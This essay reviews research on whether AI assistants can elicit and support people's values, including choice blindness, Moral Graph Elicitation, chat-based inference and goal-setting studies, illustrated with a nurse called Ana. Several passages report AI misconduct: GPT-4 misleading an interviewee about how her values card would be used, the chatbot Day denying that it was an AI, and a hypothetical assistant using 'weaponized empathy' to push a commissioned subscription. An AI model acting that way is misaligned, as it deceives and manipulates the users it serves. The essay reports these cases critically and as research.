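Experiments can test whether people have settled preferences that a good question will bring out, though they cannot determine what makes something valuable. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave 261 male students pairs of bets with similar average winnings. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and the riskier bet a 33 per cent chance of winning $16, with small losses otherwise. The students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play and later priced each bet separately.

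Many participants chose the safer bet and then put a higher price on the riskier one. In the largest of the three experiments, 127 of 173 students did this every time they had chosen the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, so the riskier bet's $16 prize pulls its price up, but that when choosing between bets they pay more attention to the chance of winning.

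The result is robust. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding in 1979 but reproduced it. *The construction of preference*, Slovic's review of two decades of such work, concludes that people often construct their preferences while answering, so questions that ought to be equivalent produce different rankings.

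However, people don't guide their lives by their preferences about bets like a one-in-three chance of $16, so these findings may not apply to values. *Values and preferences*, a review of this research, also points out that "constructed" can mean only that a preference varies with context, and that in this sense every preference is constructed, because people's goals vary with context too. Ana might want quiet after a shift and company on holiday while always valuing both. The reversals do show that her answer to one question, asked in one format, is a poor guide to how she ranks her two jobs.

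### Defending a choice one did not make

Choice blindness experiments test how well people know their own reasons. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants objected at the time to 46 of the 354 swaps (13 per cent). Several explained their "choice" by citing features that only the rejected face had.

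Faces matter little to most people, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested moral opinions instead. They asked 160 people in a park to rate statements about matters such as government surveillance, then used a trick slip of paper to reverse two of the statements. When participants read out and explained their answers, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversal. People with strong views missed fewer reversals, but even when they had marked the extreme end of the scale, they missed almost a third.

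Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested whether misleading people about their own political opinions changes those opinions. They altered two of the opinions that each of 140 people had just recorded on a tablet. Half of the participants only had to confirm the displayed answers, and the other half also had to explain them. Participants corrected about half of the alterations. When they accepted an altered answer and rated the same issue again a few minutes later, their opinion had moved about 22 points further towards the false answer, on a 100-point scale, than when they had corrected it. A week later the difference was about 13 points. The shift was larger among people who had argued for the false answer, and a second experiment with 232 people replicated these results.

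This experiment is the most direct evidence here for the formation view. Clarification consists of explaining one's values aloud, and in the experiment this strengthened opinions that the participants had never held. That is uncomfortable for anyone building an assistant. If an assistant wrongly summarised Ana as someone who puts financial security first and asked her why, her answer might help make it her priority.

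Something similar may affect the ratings developers use to train chat assistants. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI answers. On four trials per person, Wu then presented the rejected answer as the one they had picked. The participants did not object to 91 per cent of the 200 swaps. They had no stake in the answers and couldn't see the two side by side again, which probably made the swaps easier to miss.

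Recent work suggests that people in choice blindness experiments notice more swaps than they report. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose between photographs on a computer, which showed the wrong picture on eight trials. Participants reported 56 per cent of the swaps at once, but afterwards they could identify 84 per cent of them. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened on swapped trials where they said nothing. Ten people never objected during the task, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Politeness and trust also seem to affect what people report. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found that people reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less reliable.

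Some participants in the older studies therefore probably knew what they had chosen and played along, which weakens the claim that people cannot see their own reasons. It casts less doubt on the lasting shifts in opinion, because playing along can also change minds. Strandberg and colleagues cite a 1954 experiment in which people who argued for a position as a role play moved towards it. A user who politely goes along with an assistant's confident summary might be affected in the same way.

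Such methods can move people only so far. Before Argentina's 2015 presidential election, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, reversed two of the answers that each of about 2,400 people had given online about their political opinions. The participants left 55 per cent of the reversals uncorrected, though they were less confident in them than in their real answers. The researchers then told everyone that their opinions were closer to those of the candidate they opposed. Only 5 per cent changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9 per cent of a group with unaltered answers, a difference that could easily be chance. An earlier Swedish study had found changes in voting intention, so the effect may depend on how entrenched the political sides are. By analogy, an assistant might shift how Ana weighs pay against evenings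 at home much more easily than whether she cares about her children.

### What decision aids achieve

Medicine has the best-tested practice of helping people clarify their values. A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that describes the benefits and harms of each treatment or screening option and helps patients work out which of these matter to them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a review by the research network Cochrane, combined 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants, covering 71 decisions.

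People who used an aid were 1.75 times as likely as people given usual care to make an informed choice that matched their values, based on 21 of the trials. They also scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge, and about 8 points lower on a scale of how unclear they felt about their values. The reviewers have high confidence in the results on knowledge and clarity, and moderate confidence in the result on matching choices. The aids made no difference to how much people regretted their decisions.

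Because the aids combine information with clarification, much of the benefit may come from the information. To isolate the effect of clarification, Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021), in *Clarifying Values*, reviewed 33 articles testing 43 exercises in which patients actively work out what matters to them. Across 11 trials, the exercises reduced the share of people whose choice conflicted with their stated values by 4 percentage points. They also slightly reduced decisional conflict, a measure of how uncertain, uninformed and unsupported people feel about a decision, by 0.2 standard deviations. Only about half of the 43 trials concerned decisions that people really faced.

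The most successful exercises used multicriteria decision analysis, in which people say how much each consideration matters and a formula scores the options. Suppose Ana gives money a weight of 50, evenings 30 and sleep 20. She rates the night post 90 out of 100 for money, 30 for evenings and 20 for sleep. She rates her present job 40, 80 and 80, in the same order.

Night post: 0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.2 × 20 = 58

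Present job: 0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.2 × 80 = 60

The present job scores slightly higher, but if she moves ten points of weight from evenings to money, the night post leads by 64 to 56. Few people know their own priorities to within ten points, so the way she is asked for the weights could decide the result.

There are signs of this in the medical trials, where Witteman and colleagues report that different methods led people to rank the considerations differently. In research on prostate cancer screening, choosing between hypothetical tests made men slightly less likely to name the risk of dying as the most important consideration, while rating and ranking the considerations directly led them to give that risk more importance. Neither exercise changed how many intended to be screened.

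A match between choices and stated values is weaker evidence than it appears, because the exercise may have produced the match by changing what people say they value. Witteman and colleagues also warn that decision analysis may do well partly because it shows people which option fits their answers, and the trials then score them on whether they chose it. *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* (Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues, 2024) tested an exercise that tailors its questions to earlier answers. The exercise improved the match between choices and values, but people felt no clearer about their values and no less conflicted.

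### What would count as success for Ana

On the discovery view, an assistant succeeds if it brings Ana closer to what she would want for herself with better information. Her answer should then stay the same when she learns accurate facts about night work and when the assistant asks in a different way. If she puts evenings at home first when she assigns weights, compares sample rotas and talks to her sister, the assistant has probably found a value she already held. If the order changes each time, either the questions are poor or Ana has no settled ranking.

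On the formation view, that last possibility need not mean the conversation failed. If the two jobs are on a par, Ana may settle the matter by committing to one. She can still go wrong, for instance by relying on false beliefs about sleep or by accepting a description that does not fit her. She might tell the assistant that she is taking the post "for the children" and find within a month that this does not seem true. Success therefore depends partly on what happens when she later tries to live by what she said.

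Laukkonen and colleagues want users to consent to the goals that a system holds them to. But if the conversation helps form those goals, Ana cannot fully consent to them at the start. She would need chances to reject the assistant's wording during the conversation and to reconsider the goals later.

Ana's later approval is useful evidence on both views, but it isn't enough, since people can come to approve of opinions that someone else inserted into their answers. Whoever assesses the assistant must also ask how she came to approve and whether she was manipulated. Her own account of the decision from before the first conversation would help. If she turns the post down and says six months later that her evenings had always mattered most, assessors could at least compare that claim with her earlier account.

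## How an AI system can learn a person's values in conversation

An assistant can learn what a person values by interviewing them, inferring it from their everyday messages, or giving them a questionnaire. The assistant may later act on the resulting record, so it matters how well the record reflects the person's values and how much of it came from the assistant.

### From a verdict to a values card

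Klingefjord and colleagues designed Moral Graph Elicitation to decide how a chatbot should answer contentious requests. It combines an interview, which describes one person's value, with a vote on which values are wiser. They tried it with 500 Americans who matched the country's population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three requests that ChatGPT might receive. In the first, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. The second is about a boy who refuses to do his homework, and the third is about the weapons that rioters used on 6 January 2021.

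Participants first said what the chatbot should take into account. Many people begin with a verdict or a slogan, so the interviewer, OpenAI's model GPT-4, tried to get from there to attentional policies, the things a person looks for when choosing. It could ask about:

- what the person pays attention to in similar choices
- the good thing that a rule is there to protect
- a time when the person lived by the value
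- someone they admire for it, and what that person would notice.

The model then checked whether the participant cared about these things for their own sake and drafted a values card with a title, a one-sentence summary and a short list of things to look for. Participants could ask for changes. If an earlier card seemed to describe the same value, the system offered them that one instead. About 97 per cent of participants ended up with a card.

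Suppose Ana begins by saying "family comes first". When the interviewer asks about a time she acted on this, she remembers refusing an extra shift because her daughter had gone quiet at dinner and she wanted to be awake enough to find out why. The card describing her value might be called "Waking Presence" and list "moments when a child is about to confide in me" and "signs that I am too tired to listen". An assistant could infer that a job with free evenings would help her only if it also left her with enough energy to listen.

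### The abortion interview

Klingefjord and colleagues published the interview that began with the most ideological answer to the abortion question. The participant said the girl should do what Jesus would want and that abortion was murder. When the model asked for a personal story, she repeated the commandment against killing. When it asked again, she said that in college she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. Looking back, she noticed how scared she had been and how little she had considered the outcome. The model drafted a card called "Religious Adherence", with an instruction for ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs.

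The interview moved from a slogan to an experience, which an opinion poll would not have done. But some of the card's content came from GPT-4 rather than from her. *SparkMe* (2026), a study of AI interviewers, defines a leading question as one that introduces new content, contains a presupposition or evaluates the person's answer. Several of GPT-4's contributions fit that definition. It suggested that she valued maturing and reflecting, and it asked whether consulting the Bible made her more confident, and she said yes. The card mentions feelings of "loyalty and blessing", though she had used neither word, and it leaves out her belief that abortion is murder.

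She also objected to the card because it would encourage Muslims and Buddhists to follow their own faiths. The model replied that the card was specific to her and would not guide conversations with all users. That was misleading, because the exercise was meant to combine participants' cards into a guide for a shared model. She eventually accepted the card "only with fellow Christians", but the transcript ends without a revised version.

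Leading questions are sometimes appropriate. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) counts them when grading AI interviewers, but notes that some interviewing styles use them deliberately. A challenge might help Ana notice that two of her commitments conflict. But if the assistant will act on what it learns from the conversation, the record should distinguish her words from its own.

### Deciding which value is wiser

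Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another in a particular context if a person who learned to choose by the first would no longer need the second. The wiser value might, for example, balance the second with something else that matters.

To collect these judgements, GPT-4 wrote stories about people who move from one value to another. In one, someone who wanted to instil discipline realises that discipline was meant to give a sense of achievement, and that curiosity is a better way to get it. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser, answering yes, no or not sure. If a majority said yes, the system drew an arrow from the first card to the second and labelled it with the context. The cards and arrows form the moral graph.

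PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages by the links between them, then finds the leading card for each context. Each arrow counts in favor of the card it points to, and arrows from high-ranking cards count for more.

Take three cards about how to advise a parent who has an offer of night work. "Steady Provision" looks for ways to keep the household secure, "Waking Presence" looks for time when the parent is rested enough to listen, and "Shared Decision" looks for what everyone in the family can live with. Twenty people judge each story:

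| Move in the story | Yes | No | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady Provision → Waking Presence | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| Waking Presence → Shared Decision | 11 | 6 | 3 |

Both moves have a majority, so both become arrows. In a common version of PageRank, each card gets 0.15 plus 0.85 times the score of any card that points to it. (A card with several outgoing arrows divides its score among them.)

Steady Provision: 0.15

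Waking Presence: 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.28

Shared Decision: 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.28 = 0.39

Shared Decision wins with fewer yes votes because it inherits support from Waking Presence. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know and then following up the referrals. The method can pick up expertise that a simple vote would miss, but in this example, if just one of the 11 had been unsure, the second arrow would disappear and Waking Presence would win. The method also assumes that Shared Decision is wiser than Steady Provision, although nobody compared the two.

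The trial produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle, where following the arrows leads back to the starting value. To check whether the ranking reflected relevant experience, Klingefjord and colleagues looked at 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these conversations was "Informed Autonomy". As more votes came in, it rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one value on one question. Treating these participants as the experts is also a moral judgement, which some opponents of abortion would reject.

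### What the approval figures show

At the end, participants saw their own card beside one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise. About 89 per cent thought their card ended up in a fair position, and a similar share felt that the process represented them well. Klingefjord and colleagues also tested an alternative, in which people write and vote on short statements, on two other groups of 300 Americans, and it did worse on such questions.

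People are more likely to accept rules for a chatbot if they think the process was fair. Their approval does not prove that the cards were accurate, since the choice blindness experiments found that people often accept and defend answers they never gave. It also does not prove that the leading values are wise, because participants saw only a small part of the graph and the model wrote its stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the votes. Researchers could test this by showing some participants a reversed story, in which a parent moves from curiosity to discipline. If most of them also agreed that the parent had become wiser, the votes would mainly reflect how the stories were written.

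The interview is more useful than the graph for an assistant that serves one person. Even if most Americans thought Shared Decision was wiser than Waking Presence, that would not show what Ana values. The assistant could offer her the Shared Decision card and ask whether it is better than her own.

### Schwartz's questionnaire

Values cards are hard to compare between people because everyone's card can be different. Psychologists who want comparable scores often use a questionnaire by Shalom Schwartz, who defines values as broad goals that guide people's lives across situations. He arranges them in a circle, where neighbouring values, such as stimulation and pleasure, tend to be compatible and opposite ones, such as stimulation and conformity, tend to conflict.

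The current version, the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, has 57 short descriptions of a person, three for each of 19 values. One describes someone who thinks it is important to care for nature. Respondents rate how much each person is like them, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (very much). Some people give high ratings to everything, so researchers subtract a respondent's average across all 57 items from their average for each value. If Ana gives 6, 5 and 6 to the items about caring for people close to her, her average for that value is 5.67. If her overall average is 4.2, her adjusted score is 1.47, so she rates caring well above most other things.

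*Value Portrait* (2025), which uses an earlier version of the questionnaire to assess language models, treats people's scores as the best available record of their values. People are less tempted to give a respectable answer when asked how similar a described person is to them, although they may still lack insight into themselves. The scores are much less specific than a values card. Two nurses could both score 1.47 for caring, one because she wants to be awake at dinner and the other because she wants to pay for her brother's treatment. They might need opposite advice about the night post.

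### Inferring values from a month of chat

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) studied whether a model could predict people's answers to a values questionnaire from casual conversation, and how they reacted to its predictions. They called their method the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit (VAPT). Twenty people in their twenties spent about a month chatting with Day, a chatbot that acted as a curious friend. Day's instructions did not mention values. Participants sent an average of 159 messages each, about work, family, games and anything else on their minds, and filled in Schwartz's questionnaire. A model then used the chats to predict each person's answers to all 57 items.

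In a two-hour interview, participants explored a map of the topics they had discussed and rated answers that a model had written in their voice. They also compared a chart of their questionnaire scores with a chart of the model's predictions, without knowing which was which.

The model's predictions matched participants' answers exactly 30.1 per cent of the time and were within one point 63.6 per cent of the time. Random guesses on a six-point scale would match exactly 17 per cent of the time and be within one point at most half the time. But this is a weak comparison, because a model can do well by predicting what most people say. For the value of freedom to develop one's own ideas, the predictions were within one point 75 per cent of the time, but agreement corrected for chance was 0.01, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most participants probably gave similar answers on this value, and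 the predictions did not distinguish those who cared about it more.

Fifteen of the 20 people thought the chart from their own questionnaire represented them better than the model's chart. The other five preferred the model's, and their reasons reveal weaknesses in the questionnaire. One had misread some of the items. Another, who was Korean, thought Koreans tended to choose answers in the middle.

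The model tended to overestimate how much people valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition and power. Yun and colleagues think it probably inherited this bias from its training data. An assistant with the same bias might keep recommending independence to someone like the convert in the monastery and take his polite replies as confirmation.

Some mistakes came from reading too much into small details, as when the model took a participant's cheap kebab lunch as evidence that he did not care about wealth. Others came from assuming that people did not care about things they had not mentioned. One man had never discussed national security with Day, so the model gave it 2 out of 6 on his behalf, but he had given it 5. After reading the model's explanation, he started to doubt his own answer. Similarly, if Ana complained about rent all month and never mentioned her children,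 an assistant could wrongly conclude that money mattered more to her than her children did.

### Conviction and "weaponized empathy"

By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues treat this as a finding about perception. The explanations were fluent and personal, and some participants changed their view of themselves after reading them. People can also recognise themselves in fairly general statements. When participants rated answers to questions they had written, the answers based on their chats averaged 4.8 out of 6 for "like me", while answers based on random values still averaged 3.7.

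Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses its apparent understanding of people to deceive or steer them. Suppose an assistant knows how much Ana's evenings mean to her, and its maker earns a commission on a meal-delivery service. The assistant could present an expensive subscription as a way to get her evenings back. The more accurately it had described her values before, the more she might trust the recommendation.

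Yun and colleagues argue that people are used to spotting ulterior motives in one another, partly by reading facial expressions and partly because human motives are familiar. A chatbot's aims depend on its training and its owner, which users can't see. The study did not test whether a system could exploit people this way, but it did show how readily people confide in a friendly chatbot, since participants chatted for 3.3 hours on average when only 40 minutes were required. In one published excerpt, Day denied being an AI.

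To reduce the risk, Yun and colleagues want developers to separate emotional support from suggestions and let users inspect the system's reasoning. They also recommend adding "friction", such as asking for the user's view before showing the model's, or giving reasons against an inference as well as for it. These measures would help against unintentional errors, but less against a company that wanted to mislead users, because it could also write a misleading explanation.

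### Different values with different people

People present themselves differently to different people, so an assistant that sees only one relationship may get a partial picture. In *Value Faces*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) analysed 79 chat histories from 18 people and built a separate profile for each relationship, using ten of Schwartz's values. If a conversation contained no evidence about a value, their model recorded "no data". In early tests without that option, models gave low scores to values that had not come up, the same error that affected the man in the VAPT study.

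Before seeing their profiles, participants answered questions such as whether they showed more concern for achievement with one person than with another. Excluding neutral answers, participants agreed with the system about the direction of the difference 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. The test covered only the differences that the system rated largest for each person, so its accuracy on smaller differences is unknown.

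Koo and colleagues do not treat any of the profiles as the authentic one. Ana might sound cautious with her manager and adventurous with her sister, and both could be sincere. Chat histories also leave things out. One participant texted his friends but phoned his father about anything substantial. The model also made errors of interpretation, taking another participant's joke with his mother literally. Several participants spotted such mistakes because the system showed them the conversations behind each score.

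### Do elicited values predict choices?

An assistant can ask a user what she wants during a conversation, but if it answers a job offer while she is asleep, it has to predict her choice. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) tested how much an interview helps with such predictions. An AI interviewer spent about an hour asking each of 46 adults ten open questions, followed by three to five more based on their answers. The participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas in which values conflict. Another model read each transcript and tried to predict that participant's answers.

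The model scored 40.0 per cent with the full transcript of the hour-long conversation and 39.2 per cent with no information about the person, which is not a reliable difference. Always choosing the most common answer among the other participants scored 40.7 per cent.

Su and colleagues had a different model examine the wrong predictions on the multiple-choice questions. In 85 per cent of them, it found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's actual choice over the alternatives. The interviews' follow-up questions did improve guesses about people's self-reported personality types. But knowing that Ana is loyal is not enough to predict whether she would put a short-staffed ward or her children first on a particular evening.

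The dilemmas were hypothetical and came straight after the interview, so the study does not show how well interviews predict what people do months later. The interview covered general topics, such as people's fears and relationships, rather than any particular decision. Su and colleagues suggest asking about past behaviour in situations that closely resemble the choice to be predicted. Four fixed questions that partly took this approach did no better than the adaptive ones among the 26 people who answered both.

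Evidence closer to the task seems to help. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), language models summarised a person's past ratings as a written description of their values. The descriptions kept more than 70 per cent of the information useful for predicting the same person's other ratings. Rating examples is much simpler than choosing a job, but the result suggests that an assistant would learn more from how Ana handled her last three shift changes than from her views on life in general. Moral Graph Elicitation asks about particular contexts and past choices, which should be an advantage, but Klingefjord and colleagues measured whether people felt represented, not whether the cards predicted what they did later.

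### Comparing the methods

| | Interview | Inference from chats | Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | Most people in Klingefjord and colleagues' trial felt well represented, but Su and colleagues' interviews did not improve predictions of choices | In Yun and colleagues' study, 63.6% of predicted answers fell within one point of the person's own | 15 of Yun and colleagues' 20 participants preferred their questionnaire chart to the model's, but the scores cover only broad values |
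| **Burden** | About 15 minutes for a values card, or an hour for a general interview | Little extra effort if the messages already exist | About 20 minutes |
| **Privacy** | People choose what to tell, but the stories can be intimate | The system may read messages that people wrote for other purposes, including messages from others | The system sees only the answers, though these still form a profile |
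| **Suggestion** | High, because the model words both the questions and the card | Lower while people chat about other things, but high once the model explains its conclusions | Lower, because everyone gets the same wording, though loaded phrases can affect answers |

The accuracy figures are based on different standards, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. It is easier for a card to make a person feel well represented than to predict what they will choose. The study of chats judged the model's accuracy against the questionnaire, so it could not show that the model had learned something true that the questionnaire missed.

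Inference takes the least effort, but it carries the greatest privacy risk. In a study by Yun and colleagues, 17 of the 20 participants worried about companies using such technology to build value profiles, although most had not felt uneasy about the study's own analysis. The participants' chats also contained details about people who had never agreed to take part, including the politics of one participant's mother. Koo and colleagues reduced the risk by replacing names with labels, running the model on university-managed computers and deleting the messages after analysis, but the model still had to process what the other people in each chat had written.

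The methods could also be used to check one another. After Ana talked through her last few decisions about shifts, the assistant could mark any phrase on her card that it had introduced. If she allowed it to use her messages, it could ask her whether its inferences were right and show her the evidence for each. For example, a month of complaints about money might mean that she wants the better-paid job, or only that her rent has gone up.

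## Helping people act on what they value

Ana may agree with every word on her values card and still miss dinner at home because she says yes when her manager asks her to stay late. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reviews the research on why people fail to do what they intend. Experiments that produced a medium-to-large change in people's intentions changed their behaviour by only 0.36 standard deviations (d = 0.36). With an effect of that size, the average person whose intentions changed does better than about 64 per cent of the comparison group.

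Most of the gap between intention and action comes from people who intend to act and then don't. Some forget. In one experiment, 8 per cent of healthy young participants forgot what they meant to do after a five-second delay, and 24 per cent forgot when something else divided their attention. Others miss a brief opportunity, fall back into a habit or avoid checking their progress because they would rather not know. Some goals also require money, time or other people's cooperation. Sheeran and Webb note that how closely people's actions follow their intentions varies with socioeconomic status.

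An assistant could respond in at least three ways. It could help Ana choose goals that fit her values, plan when and how to act, or remove obstacles.

### Goals that fit the person

The psychologists Kennon Sheldon and Andrew Elliot call a goal self-concordant when it is consistent with a person's developing interests and core values. Their *Goal Striving, Need Satisfaction, and Longitudinal Well-Being* (1999) proposes that people put more sustained effort into such goals and so reach them more often. In this model, reaching them also does more for people's well-being, because the work gives them daily experiences of autonomy, competence and connection to others.

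Researchers measure self-concordance by asking people why they pursue a goal. Respondents rate four reasons, often from 1 to 5: because someone else wants it or the situation demands it (external), because they would feel guilty otherwise (introjected), because they believe it is important (identified), and because they enjoy it (intrinsic).

Self-concordance = (intrinsic + identified) − (introjected + external)

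Suppose Ana rates "apply for the night post" 1 for enjoyment, 3 for importance, 4 for guilt and 5 for outside pressure. Subtracting the last two ratings from the first two gives a score of 4 − 9 = −5. She rates "be awake at dinner on weekdays" 5, 5, 2 and 1, for a score of 7. The formula can underrate the first goal, though. If Ana wants the money because she values providing for her children, she might reasonably rate that reason as "important" or as "the situation demands it", and her score would depend on which she chose.

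Sheldon and Elliot's model fitted three sets of data collected from people over time. Later work by Richard Koestner and colleagues found that having autonomous reasons for a goal was substantially related to progress, while feeling pressured was not. Sheeran and Webb also report that intentions predict behaviour better when they come from people's own beliefs than from social pressure. But these are correlations, and people who are free to choose goals they love may also have more time to pursue them. Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, did not find the link. The correlation between 323 workers' self-concordance and their progress two weeks later was −0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. Two weeks may be too short for a difference in sustained effort to appear.

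### Deciding in advance when to act

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer studied a simpler technique, the implementation intention or if-then plan. The person names a situation and an action: "If my manager asks me to stay late, then I will say that I'll check at home and reply in an hour." *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions* describes two processes that probably make such plans work. The situation comes to mind more readily, so the person notices it, and a strong mental link between the situation and the action makes the action easier to start. With such a plan, Ana doesn't have to weigh her values while she is tired and her manager is waiting.

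A 2006 meta-analysis of 94 studies with more than 8,000 participants found that making a plan had an average effect of d = 0.65 on reaching goals. Most of the comparison groups had also set the goal, so this was the benefit of adding a plan. Newer estimates are mostly lower. Across 642 tests, the average effects range from 0.27 to 0.66 depending on the type of outcome, and effects were larger when people were highly motivated and rehearsed their plans. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (Breitwieser and Reinelt, 2026) reports an effect of 0.31 across 42 studies.

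Some programmes add mental contrasting, in which people imagine the outcome they want and then the obstacle most likely to prevent it. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions*, Wang, Wang and Gai (2021) found an average effect size of 0.34 across 21 studies. They warn that the true effect may be smaller, because studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published. The effect was 0.47 when participants worked with an experimenter and 0.28 when they worked from a document. A chatbot resembles both in some ways, so we can't predict its effect from either figure.

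The evidence for if-then plans is stronger than the evidence for self-concordance, because researchers can randomly assign people to make a plan. But an if-then plan doesn't have to reflect a person's values, so Ana could also use one to accept every extra shift.

### What a person is really able to do

No amount of planning will get Ana home by six if the rota keeps her on the ward until eight. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, use the capability approach to describe how AI could change a person's circumstances as well as their habits. In their model, the things a person can do and be (b) depend on how they use (f) their resources (x), given their own characteristics (c) and the social conditions around them (s):

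b = f(x; s, c)

To read to her children at bedtime, Ana needs a book, the ability to read it, enough energy, and an employer that lets her leave on time. A single freedom can therefore be blocked in several ways. London and Heidari say it is always an ethical question whether to add to someone's resources, build their abilities or reform the conditions they live in.

They also distinguish weak from meaningful benefit. Any new option, even starting a song by voice, is a weak benefit. A meaningful benefit improves the person's basic capabilities, such as health and control over their surroundings, or advances the life plan they would endorse after informed reflection.

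The model scores each option separately on each thing the person values. Suppose Ana cares about secure rent and evenings with her children:

| Job | Secure rent | Evenings |
|---|---|---|
| Night post | 9 | 3 |
| Present job | 4 | 8 |
| Weekday clinic post | 6 | 8 |

Without the clinic post, her present job and the night post both remain candidates for her best life, because neither is better on both rent and evenings. An assistant that finds the clinic post has given her meaningful help, because that post is better than her present job on rent and equal on evenings. This comparison needs no weights, so it avoids the problem of a ten-point change in weights reversing the result. However, the model can't determine whether she should choose the clinic or the night post.

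The same reasoning rules out some well-meant interference. If the assistant hid the advertisement for the night post because it expected Ana to regret taking the job, she would lose her best option for paying rent and get nothing as good in return. London and Heidari would consider this impermissible. They allow paternalism only when the helper knows what the person would choose on reflection, the person is missing a relevant fact and cannot be told in time, and the intervention is proportionate. Their example is a man who drags a distracted friend off the wrong train. Job applications are rarely that urgent, so the assistant can nearly always tell Ana what it knows and let her decide.

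The model treats a person's values as fixed, so it can't account for an assistant that changes them while clarifying them. It also evaluates the options a person has before choosing, so it doesn't measure how well things go afterwards.

### Machine Love

Lehman (2023), in *Machine Love*, starts from relationships in which people help each other grow. He proposes that machines give people unconditional support to pursue their own growth and development, without pretending to have feelings. He borrows four principles from the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, who thought of love as a skill:

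- Care is active concern for the person's life and growth.
- Responsibility is being able and ready to respond.
- Respect means wanting the person to develop in their own way and for their own sake.
- Knowledge is an increasingly deep understanding of the person.

Respect limits the other three, since a system that cared, responded and knew a great deal could still run someone's life for them.

Lehman tested the idea in a simulation where a simple software agent moves around a grid, looking for places that meet needs such as food, safety and belonging. When he optimised the grid for engagement, it filled with attractive places that satisfied the need for belonging only slowly. The agent stayed in them longer and met fewer of its other needs. In another experiment, a language model read a log of an agent's activities and judged whether the agent was flourishing. The model wrongly treated heavy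 social media use as always bad, but corrected the mistake when it could ask the agents about their experience.

The experiments had no human participants. Lehman wrote the rules that made some places addictive, and a language model played the agents who answered the questions, so the experiments illustrate his argument more than they test it. They do suggest that an assistant should ask someone about an activity before deciding what it does for them, a lesson consistent with the errors in the chat-inference studies.

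### Doing it for her, doing it with her, teaching her

London and Heidari's three inputs help explain when an assistant should take over a task. Filling in a form for Ana adds to her resources by saving her an hour, while teaching her to fill it in herself changes her abilities. Working on the form together can do some of both.

Doing a task for Ana makes sense when she cares only about the result. By Edelman's clone test, she can let software compare pension schemes, but she would not delegate a talk with her daughter, even if the assistant could write something more eloquent. People differ in which tasks they would delegate. In one of London and Heidari's examples, cooking is a creative pleasure for one older person and a chore that keeps another independent. An assistant that ordered ready meals might save the second person time but take away something the first person values.

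Working together suits tasks that depend on Ana's judgement, such as deciding what to tell her manager. Teaching is worth the extra effort when she will need the skill while the assistant isn't there, or when she values becoming good at something. But teaching can also be an imposition. If Ana asks for a letter to her landlord after a twelve-hour shift, she may not want a lesson in tenancy law.

London and Heidari point out that once people rely on an AI system for something central to their lives, its errors can do them serious harm. Repeated use may also change where people turn for advice. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days and found that seeking advice from AI can affect how willing people say they are to seek it from other humans.

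### People follow the advice, but do they benefit?

The largest of the recent trials, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), tested ordinary advice. It recruited 2,302 adults who broadly matched the UK population. Participants chose to focus on health, careers or relationships, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one of nine groups. Eight groups spent 20 minutes discussing a personal problem with GPT-4o, whose instructions varied in how cautious, concrete and personalised its advice should be. The ninth, a control group, talked to the same model about a hobby or interest. About 95 per cent of participants came back two to three weeks later.

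By then, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the hobby group. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62 per cent said they had followed it. Giving the model personal information about the user raised the share who said they had followed the advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent.

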